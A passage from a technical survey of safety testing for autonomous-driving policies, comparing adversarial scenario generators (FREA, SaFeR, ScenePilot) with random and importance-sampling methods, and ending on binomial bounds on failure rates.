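At 0.9 it can still be far off. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m from a stopped vehicle, and can avoid a crash only by braking fully at once. Leaving the discount aside, full braking has a Q of −1 and any other action has a Q of 18. If half the recorded drivers braked fully in that state, the best fit is

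V = 0.9·(−1) + 0.1·18 = 0.9,

and the method marks a solvable state as infeasible. V falls to zero only if two thirds of the drivers braked fully. The discount lowers that share when the crash is further off, and a network also borrows from similar states, so the real error could go either way. But few drivers wait until the last moment and then brake as hard as they can, so the recordings contain least evidence of an escape in the boundary band, where the test needs it most.

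Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the learned region is unstable under different settings, mainly because the data are limited. They chose 0.1 m and 18 because those values kept the average of V near zero in trials. They also plotted the region and found that the infeasible part grew with the car's speed, as expected. They did not compare the boundary with known escapes in either check.

The adversary's reward does not mention hitting the tested car. It grows as the adversary approaches a point on the tested car's route, with a bonus of 15 for arriving and a penalty of 15 for hitting another background vehicle. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes an action more likely when its *advantage* is positive, meaning that it turned out better than expected. FREA switches between two advantages:

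A = A_reward, if the tested car is inside the region both before and after the step;
A = −A_danger, otherwise.

A_danger is roughly the amount by which the step raised V*. The adversary therefore learns to pressure the tested car while the car can still escape and to back off once it can't. Chen and colleagues print the second term with a plus sign, but it should be a minus to match their stated aim of reducing the danger.

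When several adversaries are active, the program checks each one separately against the tested car. It would therefore miss a case where two vehicles each leave the car a way out but together block every exit.

The first experiment used Expert as the tested car at junctions in two simulated towns, Town05 and Town02. One baseline was an unconstrained PPO adversary. Another, FPPO-RS, deducts a penalty from the adversary's reward whenever the tested car is outside the region. KING, which optimises the paths of other vehicles to cause a crash, ran only in Town05 and with fewer vehicles. Each cell gives the Town05 result first.

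| Adversary | Collision rate | Infeasible share of the path to the crash | Gap when the car first left the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| KING | 76.7% / – | 66% / – | 7.5 m / – |
| PPO, no constraint | 37.5% / 30.0% | 36% / 51% | 10.6 m / 12.4 m |
| FPPO-RS | 11.3% / 24.3% | 35% / 45% | 9.1 m / 9.2 m |
| FREA | 5.0% / 5.7% | 31% / 27% | 6.3 m / 4.9 m |

The last two columns are computed from FREA's own learned region, so they can show that the adversary respects the region but not that the region is correct. A low collision rate could also mean that the test is easy, but FREA produced more near misses than ordinary traffic and about as many as FPPO-RS.

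Chen and colleagues then tested Expert and a second driving system, PlanT, against adversaries trained on one or the other. The overall score combines collisions with four other measures, such as route completion, and higher is better.

| Traffic | Car used in training | Expert: collisions | PlanT: collisions | Expert: overall score | PlanT: overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0% / 0% | 1% / 1% | 94 / 93 | 90 / 90 |
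| PPO | Expert | 36% / 40% | 61% / 70% | 76 / 72 | 65 / 57 |
| PPO | PlanT | 26% / 21% | 45% / 51% | 80 / 80 | 72 / 67 |
| FREA | Expert | 4% / 9% | 10% / 10% | 89 / 83 | 86 / 79 |
| FREA | PlanT | 5% / 14% | 9% / 17% | 90 / 82 | 87 / 79 |

FREA's results depend much less on which car the adversary trained against, which makes the test fairer to a new system. They also separate the two drivers, Expert and PlanT, less clearly. In Town02, their collision rates differ by only one to three percentage points.

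Training with FREA's adversaries reduced crashes in ordinary traffic in Town05 but not in Town02. In Town05, the FREA-trained policy crashed in 3 percent of ordinary runs, compared with 11 percent for a policy trained in ordinary traffic and 17 percent for one trained with the unconstrained adversary. In Town02, all three crashed about 40 percent of the time. When FREA's adversaries were present, the FREA-trained policy crashed least in both towns, at 31 and 73 percent, compared with 36 to 39 and 79 percent for the other two.

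### SaFeR: choosing among likely moves

FREA's adversaries sometimes crossed a solid line or reversed to attack a second time. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, March 2026) restricted the attacker to moves that are probable under a model of real traffic. The model predicts a vehicle's next motion *token*, a combination of acceleration and turning rate, much as a language model predicts the next word. Acceleration and turning rate can each take 63 values, which gives 3,969 tokens.

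Cui and colleagues learned the feasible region with the same method as FREA, from 300,000 samples of two driving models, SMART and DiffusionPlanner. They did not train a separate adversary. SaFeR picks the attacker's move by a short search, twice a second:

1. The traffic model gives every token a probability.
2. SaFeR keeps the 20 most probable tokens, which form the *trust region*.
3. It computes where each of these would put the attacker and evaluates V for the resulting state.
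4. If V ≤ 0, the token's loss is the distance between the attacker and the tested car. If V > 0, the loss is V + 50.
5. The attacker makes the move with the lowest loss.

Suppose three tokens would leave the cars 12, 9 and 6 m apart, with V values of −0.8, −0.1 and 2. Their losses are 12, 9 and 52, so the attacker picks the second token, which closes the gap to 9 m and leaves a way out. If all 20 tokens had a positive V, it would choose the one with the lowest V. The attacker searches only one move ahead, so it does not plan attacks that take several moves.

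Cui and colleagues applied SaFeR and four other generators to 1,000 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and 1,000 from nuPlan. They ran each generated scene in two ways. For the collision rate, the tested car repeated its recorded path and could not react. For the solution rate, DiffusionPlanner drove the car and could try to avoid the crash. The two divergences measure how far the attacker's speeds and accelerations depart from those in the recordings. Each cell lists the Waymo result first, then nuPlan.

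| Generator | Collision rate | Solution rate | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGentS | 73% / 62% | 51% / 53% | 0.26 / 0.29 | 0.61 / 0.63 |
| FREA | 54% / 59% | 72% / 69% | 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.57 / 0.57 |
| SAFE-SIM | 62% / 75% | 55% / 62% | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.51 / 0.52 |
| Adv-BMT | 92% / 88% | 32% / 31% | 0.25 / 0.29 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| SaFeR | 76% / 76% | 87% / 80% | 0.16 / 0.18 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

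Cui and colleagues conclude from Adv-BMT's low solution rate that most of its collisions are unavoidable in theory. DiffusionPlanner's failures do not prove this, however, because another policy might avoid those collisions.

The best evidence for the constraint is a test that removed it and kept everything else the same. On the Waymo scenes, the collision rate rose from 76 to 83 percent and the solution rate fell from 87 to 53 percent. The constraint therefore reduced collisions only slightly and made many more scenes solvable.

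The size of the trust region also matters. The attacker hit the replayed car in 20 percent of scenes with 10 tokens to choose from, 76 percent with 20, and only slightly more, 81 percent, with 100. Going from 20 tokens to 100 more than tripled the speed divergence, to 0.52.

DiffusionPlanner supplied part of the data behind the region and was also used to measure the solution rate. The region may therefore favour situations that suit this planner, and a planner not used in the training would give a more independent check. The collision rate also has a weakness as a measure of difficulty because the car could not react, so a scene that DiffusionPlanner solves by braking lightly counts as a success on both measures.

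### ScenePilot: separating physics from the tested driver

*ScenePilot*, from May 2026, replaces the learned region with a formula and adds a separate estimate of how likely the tested car is to crash. Ruan and colleagues aim for physically solvable cases that the tested system fails.

The formula starts from the RSS safe distance but removes the reaction time and lets both vehicles brake as hard as they can. For a rear car r behind a front car f, the *braking-limit distance* is

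d = max{ v_r²/(2a_r) − v_f²/(2a_f), (v_r − v_f)² / (2(a_r − a_f)) }.

The first term compares the two stopping distances, and the second covers cases where the cars would touch before either has stopped. If the rear car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m. A front car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² stops in 28 m, so the first term is negative. But the gap still shrinks by 3.1 m in the 1.25 s before their speeds match, and the second term gives that distance.

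The second term is wrong if the front car stops before the speeds match. With the same brakes and a stationary front car, the term gives 50 m, although the rear car stops in 25 m. In ScenePilot's settings, the tested car brakes at up to 3 m/s² and the others at up to 4 m/s², so the error can occur only when the adversary is behind.

Steering can save a car that cannot stop. ScenePilot therefore compares the available clearance with the braking limit in two directions, along the car and across it. In the direction at right angles to the coming collision, it credits the car with the distance ½at² that it could gain before impact. Each shortfall is a fraction of the braking-limit distance, or zero if there is enough room, and the score is

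σ = 1 − √(shortfall_along² + shortfall_across²).

Ruan and colleagues treat a state as physically solvable if σ is at least zero. A shortfall of 60 percent in both directions gives a σ of 0.15, and a shortfall of 80 percent gives −0.13. The score is quick to compute at every step, but computing it does not involve searching for an actual escape path. As written, the formula also gives a negative score to any vehicle straight ahead, however distant, because the two cars overlap sideways. The code presumably handles that case separately.

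The second signal is a small network Φ that estimates the tested car's risk of crashing, from 0 to 1. It learns during simulated drives by moving its estimate towards

1 if the car crashes now, and otherwise 0, plus γ·Φ(s′).

With γ = 0.95 and steps of 0.1 s, a crash that is certain to happen in two seconds gives a risk of 0.36. Crashes are rare, so most steps would give the network little to learn from. Ruan and colleagues therefore add a term that rises as the nearest adversary gets closer. Over a whole drive, these additions cancel out except for a known amount at the start, and adding that amount back recovers the original risk.

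The adversary's objective is to

maximise J_φ subject to J_σ ≥ ε,

where J_φ and J_σ are the discounted totals of risk and solvability over a drive. The threshold ε sets how much physical room the adversary should leave. Training cycles through eight values between 0 and 0.35, closely spaced near zero, and changes the value every 100 drives. The collision rate was 38 percent for thresholds up to 0.1, 11 percent between 0.2 and 0.3, and zero at 0.35.

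An average over the whole drive could hide a few unsolvable moments among many harmless ones. *Shielding* prevents this by checking σ at every step. If σ is below ε now or at the next step, the adversary learns only from whether its action improved σ. Otherwise it learns only from whether the action raised the risk. FREA switches in nearly the same way, but uses a learned region instead of a formula. Shielding does not block any action, so unsolvable moments can still occur.

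Ruan and colleagues tested ScenePilot on SafeBench, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator with eight types of scenario and ten routes for each. On every route, they trained the adversary for 3,000 drives against a controller trained with the SAC algorithm, then kept the ten most dangerous. They replayed these against three controllers, one each trained with SAC, PPO and TD3. The average collision rate was 89.3 percent, 6.2 percentage points above ChatScene, the strongest of seven baselines. SCENGE reached 82.0 percent, SCSG 73.4 percent, and the four older methods between 58 and 68 percent.

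They also retrained the SAC controller on cases from the first eight routes of each scenario type and tested it on cases from the other two. The test set had about 40 cases per type, pooled from several generators.

| Scenario type | Collision rate, ChatScene cases | Collision rate, ScenePilot cases | Collisions before retraining | After retraining on ChatScene | After retraining on ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
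| Straight obstacle | 89% | 90% | 95% | 5% | 20% |
| Turning obstacle | 70% | 84% | 85% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Lane changing | 95% | 99% | 77.5% | 55% | 12.5% |
| Vehicle passing | 93% | 89% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Red-light running | 79% | 93% | 75% | 5% | 0% |
| Unprotected left turn | 75% | 89% | 85% | 40% | 7.5% |
| Right turn | 78% | 91% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Crossing negotiation | 86% | 79% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
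| Average | 83.1% | 89.3% | 85.4% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The 6.2-point gain comes mostly from the controller that the adversary trained against. ScenePilot led ChatScene by 12 points for SAC and 7 for PPO, but ChatScene was slightly ahead for TD3. Retraining on ScenePilot's cases gave the lowest average, but ChatScene's cases worked better for the two obstacle scenarios. ScenePilot's advantage comes almost entirely from lane changes and left turns.

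The adversary caused more collisions with both signals than with either alone. In the red-light scenario, collisions occurred in 37 percent of runs with only the risk signal, 75 percent with only the physical score and 93 percent with both. For right turns, the figures were 12, 74 and 91 percent.

The three controllers receive only the distance to the next waypoint, the car's speed, its turning rate and whether there is a vehicle in front. They cannot detect a car approaching from the side, so a physically solvable case may still be unsolvable with these inputs, like the child behind the van in the first section. Retraining nevertheless cut the SAC controller's collision rate from 85 to 7 percent with the same inputs, so most of the test cases were solvable with them. Its overall score, which includes route completion, also rose from 0.53 to 0.90, which suggests that it did not simply learn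 to stand still.

Better-equipped systems crashed much less often from the start. A separate test used 100 left-turn cases generated against CARLA's autopilot. The autopilot crashed in 11 percent of them and TransFuser, which uses raw sensor data, in 16 percent, while the SAC and PPO controllers crashed in 79 and 88 percent. These cases were therefore mostly solvable, but a headline collision rate near 90 percent reflects the weak controllers as much as the generator.

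### Does FREA's boundary depend on the controller?

Ruan and colleagues object to generators that avoid every state from which the tested system cannot recover. They count FREA among these because, in their words, it defines the feasible region "for a given AV controller". They present ScenePilot's physical boundary as the remedy.

This misdescribes FREA's definition, in which V* takes the minimum over all policies. Chen and colleagues explicitly reject the region of a single fixed policy because it is too small. They also use the same learned region to test PlanT, which supplied none of the recordings.

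The criticism applies more strongly to the region that FREA learns. The method can identify an escape only if the recordings contain suitable actions, and 200,000 of the 300,000 samples came from Expert. With τ = 0.9, it can miss even an escape that half the drivers took. The learned boundary therefore depends on the recorded drivers, and Expert was also the tested car in the main experiment. Mei and colleagues are more accurate when they say that FREA works within an "estimated feasible region".

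FREA's low collision rates could mean that the region is too small, which would make its adversaries too gentle. But the rates could also be low because the adversaries receive no reward for collisions and Expert is a capable driver. In SaFeR's comparison, DiffusionPlanner failed to solve 28 to 31 percent of the scenes from FREA, which suggests that the adversaries are not too gentle.

ScenePilot's boundary depends heavily on how hard it assumes a car can brake, though not on a controller. It assumes 3 m/s², which is close to the comfort limit in Chou and colleagues' model. At that rate, a car needs more than twice the braking distance it would need at the 6.5 m/s² that Ghazal and colleagues assume. ScenePilot can therefore underestimate what a car could do in an emergency on a dry road. The formula may then steer the adversary away from solvable cases, the same fault that Ruan and colleagues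 find in FREA.

ScenePilot's limits are at least visible and easy to change, whereas correcting FREA's region requires new recordings or a new training run. Ruan and colleagues did not include FREA among their baselines, so which boundary is more accurate remains an open question. A direct test would search for an escape from each state on which the two methods disagree.

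## Comparison with random and tail-focused testing

Sampling outside the set of scenarios where failure is unavoidable shows whether a policy fails when it could have succeeded. *Random testing* draws scenarios as they occur in use and estimates how often the policy fails in them. *Tail-focused testing* concentrates on failures, so it needs fewer runs to find them or estimate their probability. Some of these methods look for the most likely failures, and others look for the worst outcomes.

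The stopped vehicle from the sampling example shows how much the results can differ. A crash is unavoidable at distances below 25 m, the tested policy crashes below 43.3 m, and the probability of each distance is proportional to that distance.

| Method | Where the tests come from | What a failure means | What the tester can estimate | Result for the stopped vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | the nominal distribution | the policy failed in ordinary use, avoidably or not | failure rate in use | of 1,000 tests, about 47 fail, 16 of them unavoidably |
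| Importance sampling of failures | ideally only failures, in proportion to their nominal probability | the same | failure rate in use, after weighting | a third of the failures are unavoidable |
| Search for the most likely failure | the most probable failing scenarios | the policy can fail in a plausible way | probability of the failure found | ends near 43 m, avoidable |
| Search for the worst outcome | scenarios with the worst safety metric | a crash can be this severe | worst severity found | ends near 0 m, unavoidable |
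| Sampling the complement | solvable scenarios, often near the boundary | a better policy would have succeeded | avoidable failure rate, after weighting | every failure lies between 25 and 43.3 m |

The benefit of excluding unsolvable scenarios depends on the testing method. After 1,000 random tests, the tester can check only the 47 failures for an escape and discard the 16 that have none. This gives the same avoidable failure rate, 3.1 percent, as filtering every draw beforehand, with far fewer checks.

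Sampling failures directly wastes a third of the tests on failures that no policy could avoid, and that share rises as the policy improves. It reaches 69 percent for a policy that crashes only below 30 m. A search for the worst crash finds only unavoidable failures, so discarding them would leave no tests.

### The cost of random testing

Random testing needs no model of the policy and no measure of difficulty, and its estimate of the failure rate is unbiased. Its drawback is the number of tests. If the policy fails with probability p, the relative standard error after N tests is

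√((1 − p) / (N·p)).

Random testing needs about 3,100 tests to estimate the car's avoidable failure rate of 3.1 percent with a relative error of 10 percent. The same precision takes 100 million tests for a policy that fails once in a million scenarios. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that automated cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and perhaps hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety.

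Simulation makes each test easier to run, but random testing still needs many episodes to find rare failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand but still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing a single fall, which is more than the humanoid needed for training. They also compared 50 versions of the policy saved during training. In random tests, 36 versions never fell, so the tests could not rank those 36.

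Near misses are much more common than crashes and carry some of the same information. In *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Åsljung (2022) fitted a statistical model of extreme events to near-collisions in traffic and extrapolated to how often collisions occur. He compared several measures of how close a situation came to a crash. One related to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable worked best and gave credible estimates. The boundary of the set of unavoidable collisions is therefore useful even to a tester who never samples scenarios from outside that set.

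### Likely failures

Let p(x) be the nominal probability density of a scenario x, and let F be the set of scenarios in which the tested policy fails. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks:

- *Falsification*: find any x in F.
- *Most-likely failure analysis*: find the x in F with the largest p(x).
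- *Failure probability estimation*: compute P(F), the probability that a scenario drawn from p lies in F.

None of these definitions mentions whether another policy could have passed.

Importance sampling addresses the third task. The tester draws scenarios from a density q that favours failures, then weights each result by p(x)/q(x). The ideal choice is

q*(x) = p(x) / P(F) for x in F, and 0 elsewhere.

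When tests are drawn from q*, every test fails and every failure has the same weight, P(F), so the estimate is exact. For the car, q* covers distances from 0 to 43.3 m and each failure has a weight of 0.047. Testers can't use q* directly because its formula contains P(F), the number they want to know.

The *cross-entropy method* approaches q* in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios, at first from the nominal distribution.
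2. Keep the most dangerous ones by the safety metric, for example the worst tenth.
3. Move the sampling distribution towards the scenarios kept, weighted by their nominal probability.
4. Repeat until the scenarios kept are failures.

For the car, the worst tenth of the tests in the first batch have distances below 63 m. If the second batch covers only those distances, in their nominal proportions, 47 percent of its tests fail instead of 4.7 percent.

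The ideal density q changes if the same scenario can end in success or failure by chance. Let f(x) be the probability that the policy fails in scenario x. Uesato and colleagues show that the ideal q is proportional to p(x)·√f(x). A scenario in which the policy fails 1 percent of the time should get a tenth as many tests as an equally common one in which it always fails, rather than a hundredth.

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, train a search program that chooses the disturbances at each moment of a simulation, such as sensor noise or the movements of other road users. The standard reward, which *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes, has three parts:

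- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance chosen;
- at a failure, a constant that is usually zero;
- at the end of a run without a failure, minus the distance by which the system missed one.

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable route to a failure earns the highest reward. Suppose a pedestrian can reach the car's path by drifting towards it for ten steps, each with a probability of 0.5. This route has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and a reward of −6.9. Another pedestrian walks normally for nine steps, each with a probability of 0.9, then makes a leap with a probability of 1 in 10,000. That route has a reward of −10.2, so the search selects the first.

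Lee and colleagues cite unavoidable crashes as a reason to consider likelihood. An oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, so a search that ignored probability could always find a collision. But considering likelihood excludes unavoidable failures only if they are improbable. In the car example, the search ends at 43 m because long distances are more common. If short distances were more common, it would end near 0 m.

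Rewarding likelihood can also prevent a search from finding any failure. The survey by Corso and colleagues includes a combined objective, c(x) − λ·p(x), which the search minimises. Here c measures how safe the run was, and λ sets how much likelihood counts. For the car, let c be the distance to spare, d − 43.3, and let p be d/20,000. The objective is then

d·(1 − λ/20,000) − 43.3.

If λ is below 20,000, the minimum is at 0 m. If λ is above 20,000, it is at 200 m, where the car stops with 157 m to spare. No value of λ makes 43.3 m the only minimum, but the survey's other version, which uses c while the policy passes and −p once it fails, ends at 43.3 m.

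Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, describe the same difficulty in reinforcement learning, where a program rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only those and never reach a failure. They used an algorithm designed for problems where rewards are scarce, and found collisions between a car and a crossing pedestrian without using the distance between them as a guide. The choice of algorithm also affects which failure the search finds. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found failures more efficiently than a tree search did, and the failures it found were more likely to occur.

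Lee and colleagues' *differential* variant comes close to sampling the complement. It runs two systems in parallel simulations and searches for the most likely scenario in which the tested system fails and a baseline does not. They used it to compare a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, with TCAS, the system it was due to replace. The baseline acts as a reference policy, so another system has passed every scenario the search finds. The search still misses avoidable failures that the two systems share.

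### The worst outcome

Falsification only requires finding a failure, but most falsification programs use a safety metric to guide the search. A common metric is *robustness*, which is positive when a run satisfies the safety requirement and negative when it violates it. Its magnitude measures by how much. Existing falsification algorithms try to minimize robustness, as Lee and colleagues note.

Whether a search finds an avoidable failure can depend on when it stops. For the car, robustness can be the distance to spare. A search that starts with an initial distance of 100 m and shortens it by 20 m at a time finds its first failure at 40 m, which is avoidable. If it continues towards the lowest robustness, it ends at 0 m. If the metric is impact speed, all initial distances up to 10 m tie for the worst result, because the car hits at its full 20 m/s before it starts to brake, and a crash is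 unavoidable at all of them. Akella and colleagues' search for the hardest test also chose impossible tests when it placed obstacles on top of the robot.

A tester who cares about severity can compare the policy's impact speed with the lowest achievable impact speed. At 20 m, the tested policy hits at 16.7 m/s, while ideal braking would still hit at 8.9 m/s. At 25 m, the policy hits at 14.8 m/s and ideal braking avoids the crash. The difference is largest at 25 m, so a search that maximizes it ends on the boundary of the unavoidable set.

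Trying to find failures quickly can also favour unsolvable scenarios. Uesato and colleagues prove that the fastest way to find a failure is to repeat the scenario with the highest failure probability. A scenario that nobody can pass has a failure probability of 1, and no other scenario can have a higher one. They train a network to predict failures using records from earlier, weaker versions of the policy. Such a network would give its highest scores to cases that every version fails, which Betten and colleagues' selection method discards.

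### What the searches gain over random testing

O'Kelly and colleagues ran one of the first large comparisons in 2018. They simulated six vehicles on a 2 km stretch of motorway in California and used recorded traffic to learn how the five surrounding vehicles behaved. The cross-entropy method varied their starting positions, headings and speeds, and 404 numbers that set how they drove. An event counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold, typically between 0.14 and 0.3 s.

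The cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling, with the largest gain for the rarest events. In 1.3 million random runs, the tested policy that did not use a camera had a time to collision below 0.14 s about 12 times per million runs. Estimates of this rate from 100,000 runs had a standard error of 9 per million with the cross-entropy method and 14 per million with random sampling.

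That comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) used to learn the sampling distribution. If random sampling had used all 600,000 runs, its standard error would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the cross-entropy method. Learning the distribution is worthwhile if the tester can reuse it or learn it in few runs. For the second policy, which drove from camera images, 20 rounds of 1,000 runs were enough, and the method was more precise than random sampling even with those runs included.

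Uesato and colleagues measured the gain separately for finding a failure and for estimating how often failures occur. They tested the humanoid and a simulated racing car that failed if it hit a wall. The table gives the number of episodes each task took. For finding a failure, this number is the median over five trained agents.

| Task | System | Random testing | Guided by predicted failures | Reduction |
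|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure | humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3 | car | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3 | humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

Guidance helps much less with estimating the failure rate than with finding a failure, because finding a failure takes only one weakness, while an accurate estimate has to account for all of them. Guidance also reduces testing time by less than it reduces the number of episodes, because the predictor has to be trained first. Random testing took 77 hours to find a fall, while guided testing took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, a 61-fold reduction in total time.

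Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, combined both tasks at the driverless-car company Waymo. They used 44,911 recorded stretches of driving, each with 32 simulated continuations, and set the threshold on time to collision so that 1 percent of the stretches counted as failures. Their method fits a Gaussian process, then picks the stretches whose results should most reduce the uncertainty about which ones fail. It can also run a smaller test with 5 of the 32 continuations. This stage was limited to the equivalent of 50 full tests.

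About 2,250 stretches drawn with the fitted model for full testing contained 51 percent of all the failures, compared with 5 percent for random draws and 5 percent for importance sampling with an older model of difficulty. The cross-entropy method found 10 percent, because it kept returning to a few kinds of failure.

Sinha and colleagues also report that their failure-rate estimate had 15 times less variance than one from random sampling. This overstates the gain over ordinary random testing, apparently because their baseline drew stretches in proportion to random scores, which adds noise. They report a relative variance of 0.135 for that baseline, but by the formula above, 2,250 plain random draws would give 0.044. Their own method's relative variance was 0.0085, about five times smaller than with plain random draws.

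Searches that control several vehicles at once can find failures that random driving almost never causes. In *MARL-OT*, Liang and Zheng (2025) trained three vehicles to surround the tested car, then used simple rules to make them brake, overtake or cut in. They tested a rule-based driving policy on seven four-lane road layouts, in five series of 200 runs each. Their method caused safety violations in 9 to 15 percent of runs, compared with 0.1 to 5.4 percent when the three vehicles chose manoeuvres at random. On a straight road it caused about 101 violations, compared with one for random manoeuvres, and where lanes merged it caused 111, compared with 54. Neither rate predicts how often the policy would fail in use, since random manoeuvres are not ordinary traffic.

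A simpler search can outperform a more elaborate one. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) compared a trained adversary with the cross-entropy method. The adversary drove ahead of the tested cars and had to make them crash while staying safe itself. In a single-lane column of cars, the cross-entropy method found 528 failures in 1,000 runs and the trained adversary found 104. On a multi-lane road, the trained adversary found 155 failures and the cross-entropy method found 118, but the adversary's runs took more than three times as long. Per hour of simulation on that road, the cross-entropy method found about 193 failures and the trained adversary about 77.

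He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, applied importance sampling to a simulation of Go2, a four-legged robot, walking over bumps and hollows. A network that predicts risk helped choose the terrain at each step from 10,000 options. They multiplied the weights of all the steps in a run to get the run's weight. From 119,990 runs, they estimated that the robot fails 3.58 times in 10,000.

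At that rate, random testing would need about 2,800 runs per failure, so it would produce about 43 failures in the same number of runs as the guided testing. The guided runs produced at least 681 failures, which is at least 16 times as many. This minimum is the number of runs that the original policy failed and an improved policy later passed.

Uneven weights can reduce such a gain. He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. The 50 trials had such uneven weights that they provided about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. The estimated failure rate was 11 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 17 percent.

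### How many of these failures were avoidable

These comparisons count failures without checking whether another policy could have avoided them. In O'Kelly and colleagues' experiment, vehicles sampled from the learned distribution boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20 percent faster. The car may have been unable to avoid some of the resulting crashes. Liang and Zheng describe a crash at a junction where a vehicle cut in twice while two others blocked the lane to the left. They note that the tested car sometimes cannot avoid a violation even when it responds promptly, yet they treat these cases as possible faults in its driving model.

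O'Kelly and colleagues chose not to exclude crashes where the car is not to blame. They argue that any rule for deciding blame runs into inconsistencies, a growing list of exceptions and subjective judgments, so they measure how likely an accident is instead. This is a strong argument against rules of blame, but it does not apply to solvability, which does not depend on blame, though it may be hard to determine.

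Comparing two policies' failure rates can show that some failures were avoidable, without a search for escapes. If policy A fails more often than policy B on the same distribution of scenarios, B must pass some scenarios that A fails, and their total probability is at least the difference between the rates. He and colleagues reduced the robot's failure rate from 3.58 to 1.47 in 10,000 by improving its policy. If both estimates are accurate, at least 59 percent of the original failures were avoidable. He and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are irreducible but do not estimate how many.

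Counting only avoidable failures can change which search looks best. In Ghazal and colleagues' comparison, the evolutionary search PAFOT averaged 179 collisions per simulated hour, and their own program averaged 136. But only 31 percent of PAFOT's collisions passed their avoidability check, compared with 60 percent of their program's, which gives roughly 56 avoidable collisions per hour for PAFOT and 82 for their program. These figures combine averages over two speed settings and rely on a rough check, so the exact gap is uncertain.

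No published experiment appears to have compared random testing, tail-focused testing and complement sampling on one system with an independent check of solvability. The FREA experiment comes closest. It ran the same driving programs in ordinary traffic, against an unconstrained adversary, and against an adversary that had to leave them a way to avoid a collision. But it did not estimate how often the programs would fail in use, and it used a learned region to determine which situations were solvable.

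### Importance sampling inside the complement

A tester can stop the search methods from returning unavoidable failures by changing the definition of failure. Let A be the set of scenarios in F that are outside the unavoidable set. With A in place of F, the three tasks become finding any avoidable failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of an avoidable failure. For the car, the ideal sampling density now covers 25 to 43.3 m, and each failure counts as 0.031. If short distances were the most common, the most likely failure would move from 0 m to 25 m.

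The tester also has to choose how strongly to concentrate the tests. Suppose again that the car's sensors miss one stopped vehicle in a hundred at any distance, which raises the avoidable failure rate to 4.1 percent. The tester draws some of 1,000 tests from the band between 25 and 50 m and the rest at random from the whole complement. Both groups follow the nominal proportions, and importance weights correct the result.

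| Share of tests aimed at the band | Avoidable failures found | Standard error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | about 41 | 0.62 percentage points |
| half | about 356 | 0.44 percentage points |
| nine tenths | about 608 | 0.96 percentage points |

Aiming half the tests at the band finds nearly nine times as many failures as random draws and also gives a better estimate. Aiming nine tenths at it finds even more failures but gives a worse estimate than random draws. Only about 95 tests then fall beyond 50 m, where the tester should expect about one failure. That failure has a weight of 9.8, compared with 0.05 for one inside the band, so it moves the estimate by a percentage point. If it does not occur, the tester sees more than 600 failures and still estimates the rate at about 3.1 percent, a quarter too low.

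## Turning test results into a bound on failure

Suppose a policy passes all 300 tests drawn independently from the same region of scenarios. Its failure rate there is unlikely to be high, though it may not be zero. If the true rate were 5 percent, the chance of passing all 300 would be 0.95³⁰⁰, about 2 in 10 million. If it were 1 percent, the chance would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent.

The same reasoning works when some tests fail. If the policy fails with probability ε, the chance of at most k failures in N independent tests is

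sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)^(N − i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i tests out of N. The tester chooses a small number β, such as 0.05, and finds the largest ε for which this chance is still at least β. That value is the *binomial bound*, also known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, and it holds with confidence 1 − β. With no failures the sum reduces to (1 − ε)^N, so

ε = 1 − β^(1/N).

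For 300 tests and 95 percent confidence, this gives 0.99 percent. A handy approximation is 3/N.

The 95 percent confidence level means that if a tester repeated the whole campaign many times, the bound would fall below the true rate in at most 5 percent of the repetitions. This guarantee requires independent draws, an unchanged policy and a number of tests fixed in advance, so the formula does not apply to tests from a random walk or an adaptive search. A tester who repairs the policy after a failure has to start again with new draws.

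### From one region to all scenarios

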